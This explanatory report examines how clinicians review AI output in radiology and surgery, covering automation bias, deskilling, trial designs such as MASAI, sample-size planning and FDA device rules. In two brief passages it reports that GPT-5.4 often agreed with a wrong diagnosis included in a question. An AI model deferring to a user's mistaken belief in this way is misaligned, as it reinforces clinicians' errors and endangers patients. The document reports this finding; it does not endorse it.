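When an AI is clearly better than radiologists at a task, a radiologist using its predictions can be less accurate than the AI alone. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) asked 11 radiologists to predict from ordinary MRI scans whether a brain tumour would light up after an injection of contrast dye. The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 69.8% unaided and 74.3% with a task-specific model's predictions, while the model alone scored 82.4%. When the model was given the radiologists' answers, it scored 84.1%,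 but the margins of error were wide enough that its gain over working alone could be chance. Radiologists also don't usually predict the effect of dye, so the model's lead may not carry over to ordinary scan reading.

The same pattern appears outside radiology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *RareLens* (2026) reports a test in which a language model for rare diseases handled 21.3% of cases correctly from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for physicians using the model and 0.8% for physicians alone.

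These results mean that a hospital can't work out a team's accuracy from its members' separate scores. They are still a poor argument for removing the radiologist from work with general-purpose models, because the radiologists outscored every model on RadLE 2.0, the set of hard cases described earlier.

Hospital records show that review varies widely between clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. A task-specific program moved suspected clots to the top of the queue and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 30% of its alarms in the first year and 12% by the second. Some rejected about half and others almost none, even after years of use.

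The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists had learned when the program was right, or that they had stopped checking it properly. Death rates were roughly unchanged, which is reassuring, but most missed clots are not fatal, so reading errors could increase without much change in the death rate.

When radiologists overrule such a program, they are usually right. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports on 32,501 scans for lung clots, in which radiologists who had used the program agreed with it 98% of the time. The program was right in 23% of the disagreements, or roughly 150 scans, and the radiologists were right in the other 500 or so. But the disagreements don't include the program's errors that radiologists failed to catch.

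### Do radiologists correct draft reports?

Draft reports show the radiologist the model's findings from the start. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot in which three radiologists wrote reports from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had put one to three errors into half of the drafts. Average reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435 with the drafts, and clinically significant errors did not increase significantly. With only three readers, the pilot could have missed a substantial increase.

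A model's draft reports can be quite good. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists rated drafts by MAIRA-X, a model built for chest X-rays, and reports written by radiologists. They found sentences with errors in 12.3% of the drafts and 11.0% of the radiologists' reports. Nobody had corrected the drafts before they were rated, so the study doesn't measure how many of the errors a radiologist would have caught when correcting them.

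Physics World reports on a hospital system where radiologists used a model's drafts for X-ray reports over five months. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. The similar counts are encouraging, but they omit mistakes that nobody noticed. The study also compared the new reports with a baseline set of similar X-rays rather than assigning drafts at random.

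The largest reported improvement comes from Aidoc, whose brain-bleed software appeared earlier. Its investigational product, First Read, drafts whole radiology reports. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes the company's preliminary study of more than 20,000 cases. Specialist radiologists reviewed the final reports without knowing which had started as First Read drafts. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

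If First Read caused those differences, it would prevent about 20 significant discrepancies in every 1,000 CT reports. But the announced figures do not establish that scans were randomly assigned to receive a draft. Hiding the drafts from the reviewers prevents them from favouring one group but doesn't make the groups comparable. More careful radiologists may have chosen to use First Read, or radiologists may have used it on easier scans. The pooled rate of major CT discrepancies that Crone and colleagues cite for ordinary reading is also 2.4%, so the comparison group may have been unusually error-prone, although definitions of a major discrepancy differ.

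Even a flawless trial of First Read would not show that a radiologist can safely correct drafts by GPT or Gemini. There is little evidence on how well clinicians review the output of general-purpose models, and most of it involves text. In a small 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, separate from their aneurysm study, six radiology trainees diagnosed difficult brain MRI scans with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. They were right 61.4% of the time with the chatbot and 46.5% with the search. The trainees read the scans themselves and described them to the chatbot in words, so they never had to catch errors in how it read an image. *RareLens* cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model barely improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored much higher.

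General-purpose models may be harder to review than products that mark an area on a scan. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language could increase automation bias, though it found no study that tested this directly. The clinician can also influence the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 often agreed with a wrong diagnosis included in the question, so a surgeon who asks it to confirm a mistaken reading may become more confident in that reading.

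### Do clinicians lose skill when they rely on AI?

To catch a model's errors, a clinician must be able to do at least part of the work without it. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out polyps. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

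The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

It is much less certain that the software caused the drop. The study was observational, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive on days without the software, which would be easier to reverse. A hospital could find out whether the doctors had lost skill or become less attentive by measuring them again after several weeks without the software.

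The result comes from task-specific software and live video of the bowel, so it can't show how much skill a radiologist would lose by correcting a chatbot's drafts. Radiologists could plausibly lose skill in the same way, and trainees may be at greater risk than the experienced Polish doctors because they could start relying on AI before they have learned to read scans alone. In an editorial on the mammography experiment, quoted by AuntMinnie, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna therefore called for particular care in preparing young radiologists.

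### What can oversight mean during an operation?

In all the reading experiments, the clinician could look at the image again before deciding. A surgeon can't undo cutting the wrong duct, so review has to happen before the cut. The surgeon also has no independent picture to check the model against, so smoke or inflamed tissue can lead both to make the same mistake.

Under the formula, even rare model errors could add substantially to injuries if surgeons miss many of them. Suppose a model mislabels the common bile duct as safe to cut in one in 200 gallbladder removals, and every error the surgeon misses causes an injury. If the surgeon catches 90% of the errors, the model causes an injury in 0.05% of operations. If the surgeon catches half, it causes one in 0.25%, close to the present rate of bile duct injury from all causes (0.28%). The model would have to prevent at least as many other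 injuries as it causes to avoid raising the overall rate.

One way to limit the damage is to let a model warn the surgeon to stop but never tell the surgeon that it is safe to go on. A false warning causes a pause and some irritation, whereas a false "safe to cut" could lead the surgeon to cut the patient's bile duct. Some risk remains because a surgeon who gets used to the warnings may assume that it is safe to continue when none appears. The breast-screening readers seem to have done something similar when they overlooked cancers that the program hadn't marked.

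A team could instead put the check at a planned pause before clipping the duct. The surgeon and an assistant would each judge whether the view was adequate before looking at the model's answer. If anyone disagreed, they would dissect further, take an X-ray of the ducts or call a colleague. This gives them minutes to think instead of seconds. A planned pause can't help with sudden bleeding, when nobody has time to consult a model or question its answer.

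Most of what a surgeon might ask a general-purpose model to do today, such as compare approaches or summarise earlier scans, can be reviewed the day before the operation. Oversight is then much the same as in radiology, provided that the surgeon looks at the scans as well as the summary.

### Which way of working catches the most errors?

A model's errors can still mislead clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the model's, although answering first should preserve their independent judgement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiography examinations, received AI feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the fall was 9.6 points. If those effects held with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the net gain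 would be more than 10 points for both groups.

Changing an assessment is useful only if the clinician has looked at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI results. Some had noticed a finding they had overlooked. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

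A hospital can avoid most of the work of a second review by showing the AI's opinion only when it conflicts with the finished report. Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023) tried this on more than 111,000 CT scans in *Cross-Check QA*. The system triggered a manual review if the report was negative, the AI result was positive and the radiologist had not opened the AI result. This happened only 46 times, so it added little extra work, and in 26 of those cases the AI had detected a real abnormality. The radiologists had read the scans without the AI's opinion, so it could not have made them less attentive.

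The method works only if the AI rarely raises false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash flagged about 80% of the normal bone X-rays in the tumour test described earlier, so using it as a cross-check would send most normal X-rays back for review. The method also saves no reading time, because a radiologist has already read every scan. A draft report can save time, but only by showing the radiologist the model's findings before they read the scan themselves.

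Another proposal is to make clinicians justify their decisions. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports Dratsch's view that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. But if radiologists have to justify only their rejections of the model's answer, accepting it becomes the easier choice. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study already said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm they doubted, for fear of legal trouble. Asking for a reason for every acceptance too would be fairer, but radiologists with a busy list could soon treat it as a formality.

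Showing the model's evidence helps less than one might expect. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, varied how much explanation accompanied right and wrong suggestions about mammograms. The radiologists tended to follow both kinds, however much explanation they had. Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output, but this would help only if the probability is lower when the model is wrong, and for many general-purpose models it is barely lower. A marked area shows the radiologist where to look, which makes a false finding quicker to reject, but it can't reveal a finding that the model missed.

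Agarwal and colleagues go further, arguing that unless radiologists can learn to combine AI predictions with their own judgement properly, hospitals should send cases to either a human or the AI alone, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. The researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also argue for separate roles in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, though they don't think complete automation is currently the best option.

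Dividing the cases between a program and a reader also changes how common disease is among the cases the reader sees. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers are more likely to miss disease when it is rare. If about 0.4% of screened women have cancer and a program correctly clears half of all the mammograms, the rate among the rest doubles to about 0.8%. That might make readers slightly more alert, although 0.8% is still very low. The same effect could make a radiologist who reviews a model's answers more likely to miss its errors as they become rarer.

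The final error rate for cases that a model handles alone is the model's own. A hospital would therefore need to know that rate for its own patients, and that the software correctly identifies which cases to pass on. Task-specific programs have come closest to meeting these requirements, and screening trials have tested some of them. General-purpose models don't yet meet them in radiology, since they still tend to give wrong answers with high confidence. A radiologist who reads the scan first and consults the model afterwards loses most of the time saving, but forms an initial opinion without the model's influence.

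## What studies would show that a model is safe to use?

Researchers have to measure how many of a model's errors reach patients when clinicians use it at work, then find out whether those errors harm anyone. A hospital can't work out the number from the model's accuracy, because a radiologist's review may catch nearly all of the errors or fewer than half. The five kinds of study below, usually done in this order, come progressively closer to answering both questions. The study sizes are approximate.

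| Study | Typical size | What counts as the right answer | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on another hospital's data | Hundreds to tens of thousands of stored cases | Biopsy, later diagnoses or an expert rereading | Researchers may leave out poor images and unclear diagnoses |
| Shadow deployment | Hundreds to thousands of live cases | The signed report, corrected by follow-up | If the report is wrong, a correct model counts as wrong |
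| Reader study | 5 to 150 clinicians, 5 to a few hundred cases | Biopsy, follow-up or an expert panel | Readers know it is a test, and disease is unusually common |
| Prospective study | A few operations to tens of thousands of scans | Tests and follow-up planned in advance | Patients treated with the model may differ from the rest |
| Randomised trial | Dozens to 100,000 patients | The same, plus what happens to the patients | Clinicians know which cases come with help |

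### What does each kind of study add?

A retrospective test is cheap, puts no patient at risk and can quickly rule out a bad model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis-warning system that hospitals were already using when an outside test found an AUROC of only 0.63. A fair test must keep the model and its cut-off fixed, include every consecutive eligible case, and count cases the software can't process. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) recommend these rules for videos of gallbladder surgery in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, and the rules suit X-rays equally well.

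A retrospective test can't show how people would work with the model. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study in which a commercial program scored 30,724 breast examinations. Sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist would have cut the reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. But no radiologist had worked that way, so the estimate assumes that radiologists would read the remaining 30% exactly as before.

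In a shadow deployment, the model runs on live cases, but the people giving care do not see its output. This exposes problems that tests on archived cases miss, such as failed uploads and answers that arrive after the radiologist has signed the report. For example, researchers in a thyroid surgery study listed on the trial-listing site Syfrah will compare how quickly a program called PTAIR, junior doctors and senior doctors recognise the parathyroid glands and a nerve that surgeons must spare. The study will take place in several hospitals, and the program will not guide the surgeon.

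The team must decide beforehand what to do if the hidden model detects a possible cancer that the clinicians missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a compromise used in an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, but any examination the software scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had marked it.

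A reader study measures what clinicians do with a model's output. The mammography experiments with deliberately wrong advice were reader studies. In a surgical example, *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to review videos with or without AI-coloured anatomy. Three of the five videos showed a real injury. A surgeon who knows that injuries are likely will look for them much harder than one performing a routine operation, so the results of such a study may not carry over to the operating room.

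A prospective study enrols real patients under a plan fixed in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites one in which an autonomous program screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. This is good evidence of accuracy, but to show that patients do better because of a program, researchers also need a comparison group of similar patients treated without it. Assigning patients at random is the most reliable way to create one.

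### What does strong evidence look like?

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the best example so far. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

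| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44.2% fewer readings.

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that are found between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. The trial is so strong because it counted them. Doctors rarely investigate a woman whose mammogram looks clear, so without two years of follow-up, nobody would know how many cancers each way of reading had missed.

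The team had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial showed, usefully, that screening with far less reading was not much worse at preventing interval cancers.

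According to ecancer, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Two randomly formed groups of almost equal size should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers found with AI were probably tumours that would not have surfaced within two years. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds should help show whether the AI only found cancers earlier, because if it did, there will be fewer left to find in the AI group.

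MASAI tested one task-specific program, so its results are not evidence that GPT, Gemini or Claude can read a mammogram. The program's makers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. The trial also used only one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

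### Why is surgery harder to study?

Severe surgical injuries are rare. If a model halved the rate of bile duct injury from 0.28% to 0.14%, a trial would need about 45,000 operations to have a 90% chance of detecting the change. In a trial of 50 operations, the expected number of injuries without the model is 0.14.

Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 97% of 252 bile duct injuries mainly to a visual illusion, so software that recognises anatomy could in principle prevent many of them. But the illusion is most likely when the gallbladder is inflamed, scarred or bleeding, and researchers have often excluded such operations or included too few of them.

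The surgeon can also affect a study's results. Mita, Mineta and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence*, compared 54 hernia repairs done with live AI guidance with 454 done without it between 2020 and 2025. Japan approved the system only in April 2024, so most of the operations with AI probably came late in that period, when the surgeons had had more practice. The surgeons may also have chosen easier patients for the new system. Either could lead to better results in the AI group, even if the AI didn't help.

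*Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) has a similar problem. Three hospitals installed software that assesses the critical view of safety during gallbladder removal, and 15 of the 18 surgeons who used it achieved better views afterwards. Surgeons may take more care when they know software is grading them. The reason might not matter to patients if the effect lasts, but a better view doesn't necessarily mean fewer injuries.

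Random assignment can still leave one group of surgeons more skilled than the other, especially in a small trial. University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a registered trial in Toronto listed as enrolling, assigns ten surgeons or fellows to operate with or without live AI guidance. Each performs five operations, and expert reviewers assess the critical view from the videos without knowing which group the surgeon was in. If five of the ten are highly skilled, there is about a one in five chance that at least four of them will be in the same group. Assigning patients instead would let every surgeon operate both with and without the AI, though surgeons might use what they learned from it in the operations without it.

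For large trials, Cosma and colleagues suggest either assigning whole hospitals to work with or without the AI, or using a stepped-wedge design. In a stepped-wedge design, all hospitals start without the AI and switch it on in random order, so researchers can compare each hospital with its own past and with hospitals still waiting. Linking the trial to a national registry would help count rare injuries.

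### How do surgeons test something new in stages?

IDEAL is a framework for introducing surgical innovations gradually, so that few patients are exposed to them while little is known about them. Its name comes from its stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study.

Stage 0 takes place before any patient is involved. For example, *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* reports that surgeons chose fewer unsafe incision lines when AI marked the anatomy. In Stage 1, a surgeon tries the innovation on a few patients. In Stage 2a, the team uses it on a small series of patients while still adjusting the design, and Stage 2b involves more surgeons and hospitals once the design is stable. In Stage 3, researchers compare the innovation with standard care, preferably in a randomised trial, and in Stage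 4 they monitor for rare or late harm.

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting the first live studies of an AI decision aid. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped write it. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reports that it has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers must describe who will use the system, where it fits into care, how people interacted with it and what safety problems arose. Two companion guidelines cover later trials. SPIRIT-AI applies to the protocol, and CONSORT-AI applies to the results, including an analysis of the system's errors. A study can satisfy every item on these checklists and still find that the AI is useless, but the checklists make a bad result easier to recognise.

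### Has anyone tested AI guidance during real operations?

Researchers have followed IDEAL and DECIDE-AI, but mostly in very small studies of task-specific systems. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) followed both. It tested a system that outlines anatomy on live video while a surgeon removes a pituitary tumour through the nose. A computer in the room produces the outlines within about a tenth of a second, and they appear on a second screen only when the surgeon presses a pedal.

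The team enrolled eight patients in London. The system worked in six operations but failed to start in the other two. There were no AI-related complications or significant distractions, but with only six operations, the true complication rate could still be as high as 39%.

The system also changed during the study. At first it outlined only the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland, and the team later added the carotid arteries, which a surgeon must not cut. In tests before the study, the model had found only 13.6% of the carotid area in the images, so a missing outline was little evidence that no artery was there. The team also retrained the model on each new patient's video. These changes are appropriate for Stage 1, which is meant to improve the design, but they mean that the six operations don't measure the accuracy of any one version.

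In *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, surgeons used a live overlay in 15 consecutive stomach operations. They found it easy to use and reported no noticeable delay. Two patients had complications, which their doctors treated without another operation. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the overlay made any difference.

Cosma and colleagues found 39 studies that directly developed or tested AI for gallbladder anatomy or safety. Of these, 24 went no further than laboratory or internal tests, and only six showed that a system could work in the operating room. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients.

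Randomised trials have produced clearer results when the outcome is common. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* describes HYPE, a trial in which software warned of falling blood pressure during 60 operations. Patients in the AI group had about a quarter as much low blood pressure as the control group, measured by both depth and duration. Sixty patients were enough to show a difference because blood pressure often falls under anaesthesia and monitors record it continuously.

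EMJ's *Machine Learning Optimises Ileostomy Use in Rectal Cancer* reports a randomised trial of a model that predicts whether the rejoined bowel will leak. Surgeons who used it created fewer unnecessary temporary stomas, and leaks did not increase. Tongji Hospital's *Using artificial intelligence to help surgeons decide on ileostomy*, a registry entry for what may be the same trial, lists a planned enrolment of 616 patients. These trials show that researchers can test AI rigorously in surgery, but they don't show that AI can recognise a duct, because neither program interprets surgical video.

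### What would a trial of draft chest X-ray reports involve?

Suppose five hospitals want to know whether their radiologists can safely correct chest X-ray reports drafted by a general-purpose model. A shadow deployment has revealed no serious problems, so they plan a randomised trial.

The protocol names one dated version of the model, because the company can change the model behind a product name such as "ChatGPT". It also fixes the reasoning setting, the image size, the software that converts the X-ray and every word of the prompt. The prompt asks neutrally for a report and leaves out the referring doctor's suspicion, since GPT-5.4 tended to agree with a wrong diagnosis when the question contained one. The radiologist still receives the request form.

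Every adult who has a chest X-ray at the five hospitals is eligible, however poor the image. A computer randomly assigns each X-ray to a draft group or a comparison group, in which the same radiologists dictate as usual. Each radiologist therefore works both ways, which largely cancels out differences in skill. If a draft fails to arrive, the X-ray stays in the draft group, because the same failure would delay patients in ordinary use.

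The primary endpoint is the share of signed reports with a clinically significant error. Two chest radiologists who don't know which reports began as model drafts read each X-ray before its report, to avoid being influenced by it. They also receive any CT scan from the following month, and a third radiologist settles disagreements. Secondary endpoints include reporting time, further scans, delays to urgent findings, and separate counts of missed and invented findings. The team saves every draft to count how many of the model's errors remained after the radiologist's review.

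The number of X-rays needed depends on the margin. If radiologists make significant errors in a share p of reports and the hospitals will accept a rise of at most d, then, for a 90% chance of success when the two groups are truly equal,

X-rays per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The study would need about 10,000 X-rays per group, or 20,000 in all, assuming an error rate of 5% and a margin of 1 percentage point. That error rate is close to the 4.8% for ordinary chest X-ray reports in Aidoc's First Read study. A margin of half a point would require 80,000 X-rays in all, but would halve the number of extra faulty reports the hospitals might be accepting.

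The team names its subgroups in advance: normal and abnormal X-rays, bedside X-rays, trainees and consultants, each hospital, and patients by age, sex and ethnicity. The trial can detect only large differences in the smaller subgroups. If 1% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, each arm of the trial will contain about 100 such X-rays. If radiologists usually miss 10 of those, the margin of error on the difference in miss rates between the arms would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Measuring that difference more precisely would require a separate reader study with several hundred collapsed lungs.

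An independent committee reviews the results after 5,000 and 10,000 X-rays. It stops the trial if the draft group's rate of significant errors is higher by at least about 2 percentage points at the first review or 1.4 at the second. Chance would produce gaps that large less than once in 1,000 trials. The committee also pauses the trial whenever an error from a draft seriously harms a patient. It doesn't stop the trial early for good results, because the hospitals need the full sample to rule out a 1-point rise in significant errors.

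If the company replaces the model halfway through, several things have to change:

- The hospitals stop giving radiologists drafts until the new version has drafted reports for a stored set of the trial's X-rays and passed a short shadow run.
- The team checks the prompt again, since wording that suited the old version may not suit the new one.
- The ethics committee approves an amended protocol, and the public registration names both versions.
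- The radiologists learn which mistakes are typical of the new version.
- The count towards 20,000 starts again, as do the committee's reviews.

Restarting the count is expensive, so the team will be tempted to pool the two halves, which can hide differences between the model versions. If the old version raised the error rate by 1.5 points and the new one lowered it by 1.5, the pooled result would show no change. Analysing the first half alone avoids this problem, but with 10,000 X-rays, the chance of demonstrating non-inferiority drops from 90% to about 63%.

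### How many local cases does a hospital need?

A hospital outside the trial still needs its own acceptance test, because a model can do worse with different scanners, patients and software, as the liver classifier described earlier did. The test should be able to show whether the model does clearly worse at that hospital, though it can't repeat the trial.

Suppose a model's drafts mentioned 90% of collapsed lungs in the trial, and the hospital wants to know if the local figure is as low as 80%. It runs the model on 140 of its own X-rays that show a collapsed lung and rejects the model if 21 or more drafts miss it. A model that finds 90% will fail this test about 4% of the time, and one that finds 80% will pass about 5% of the time. If the hospital used only 50 X-rays and rejected the model at nine or more misses, the 80% model would pass 31% of the time.

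If one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, finding 140 cases would take about 14,000 consecutive examinations, so the hospital has to select the cases from its archive. It should look for patients who had a chest drain or a CT scan that confirmed the diagnosis. Searching old reports for "collapsed lung" would find only the cases that a radiologist noticed, which are probably the easier ones.

The hospital also needs to test the model on about 400 consecutive X-rays in a shadow run, where its results don't affect care, to count false alarms, failed uploads and delays. If the model clears 90% of the normal X-rays, a sample of 400 is enough to estimate that figure to within about 3 percentage points. It is far too small to rule out rare errors. Even if the run had no serious errors, the true rate could still be about one in 130 X-rays, by the rule of three.

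### Would the model be obsolete before the trial ended?

One argument against waiting for trials is that general-purpose models change too quickly. The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, while companies have already replaced every model in the first RadLE test, from August 2025. On this argument, by the time a trial ended, hospitals could no longer buy the model it tested, and patients would have gone without a better one in the meantime.

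The objection is reasonable, but a trial's length depends mostly on its endpoint. The MASAI trial took years because interval cancers take years to appear. Hospitals that together take 500 chest X-rays a day could enrol 20,000 in 40 days, and experts might need a few more months to reread them. Many models stay in service for longer than that, especially if the company agrees in the contract to keep the tested version available. A hospital can also keep an openly available model for as long as it likes, though it may be less capable.

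When a new version of a model appears, researchers can also build on an earlier trial by running both versions on the same stored cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this for Transpara, the program used in MASAI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). This is reassuring about the software, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. They might check a better program's results less.

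The replies work less well for a general-purpose model, because an update can change how it answers altogether, whereas a new version of Transpara still returns a score from 1 to 10. They fail almost completely for rare surgical injuries, because no company is likely to keep a model unchanged for the 45,000 gallbladder operations needed to show that it halves bile duct injuries. For such uses, the evidence will have to come from registries that track successive versions. Until that evidence exists, surgeons would be using a model whose effect on injuries is unknown. A newer model's higher average score can't replace this evidence, because an average can hide a higher rate of rare injuries, as it did for robotic gallbladder removal.

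## What does the law require, and what have regulators cleared?

A doctor can show a scan to a chatbot even if nobody has run any of the studies described above. Device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom applies mainly to companies that make or sell products, not to the doctors who use them.

### When does US law treat software as a medical device?

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer that intention from advertisements, what staff tell customers and the product's design. A "not for medical use" line in the terms of service won't protect a company that advertises its software for finding tumours.

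In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
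- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The first condition excludes software that reads scans from the exemption. The FDA's January guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound images as medical images, as well as ordinary photographs that software analyses for a medical purpose. Software that analyses these images fails the condition even if a radiologist checks every answer.

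The FDA is more lenient with software that works only from text. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnosis, if the diagnosis follows clinical guidelines and the radiologist reviews it. If the same software also produces the findings from the image, the FDA will regulate it. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute therefore expects the guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI, Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

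Software that handles only text can also count as a medical device if it guides urgent decisions. One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses a radiologist's score of a head CT to recommend whether the doctor should start a stroke drug. The program never analyses the image, but it gives a specific instruction when the doctor has little time to question it. The FDA would not regulate a program that uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant, but it would regulate one that uses live measurements to predict death during the operation. Software that analyses surgical video and warns the surgeon before a cut fails both the first and fourth conditions.

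### What does a company have to prove?

Most companies use a route called 510(k). The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The company usually doesn't have to show that patients do better with its product. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025 came through this route.

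A product of low or moderate risk with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new category with its own requirements, and later products can use the first one as a predicate. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes DeepView, which assesses burns. The FDA required evidence that clinicians assess burns better with DeepView than without it. If the FDA demanded the same of a tool that drafts radiology reports, the company would need something like a reader study.

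Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. The company must provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. It can't rely on the device's resemblance to an older one.

These routes assume a fairly stable product. A company that expects to update its software can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the company will test them. In its clearance letter to UpDoc, which makes a diabetes app, the FDA said that a change consistent with such a plan needs no new 510(k). A major change to the intended use still requires a new 510(k).

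UpDoc's plan allows it to add languages and new insulin products, for example, but no change can alter the rules for calculating doses. The plan doesn't list replacing the app's language model. For a drafting tool built on GPT or Gemini, a new model version is probably the most important change to cover, and it is the hardest to describe in advance. Only 12 of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026 had a change control plan, by Innolitics' count.

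### A chatbot, a product and a hospital's own tool

The FDA generally doesn't regulate a radiologist's decision to paste a CT slice into a chatbot and ask what it shows, because it regulates products rather than how doctors practise medicine. The chatbot's maker probably hasn't sold a medical device, as long as it doesn't promote the chatbot for diagnosis. Privacy law is a more immediate problem, because a US hospital generally needs a contract with the company before hospital staff can send it identifiable scans. Even if the radiologist removes the patient's details, no regulator has checked how well the chatbot reads CT scans.

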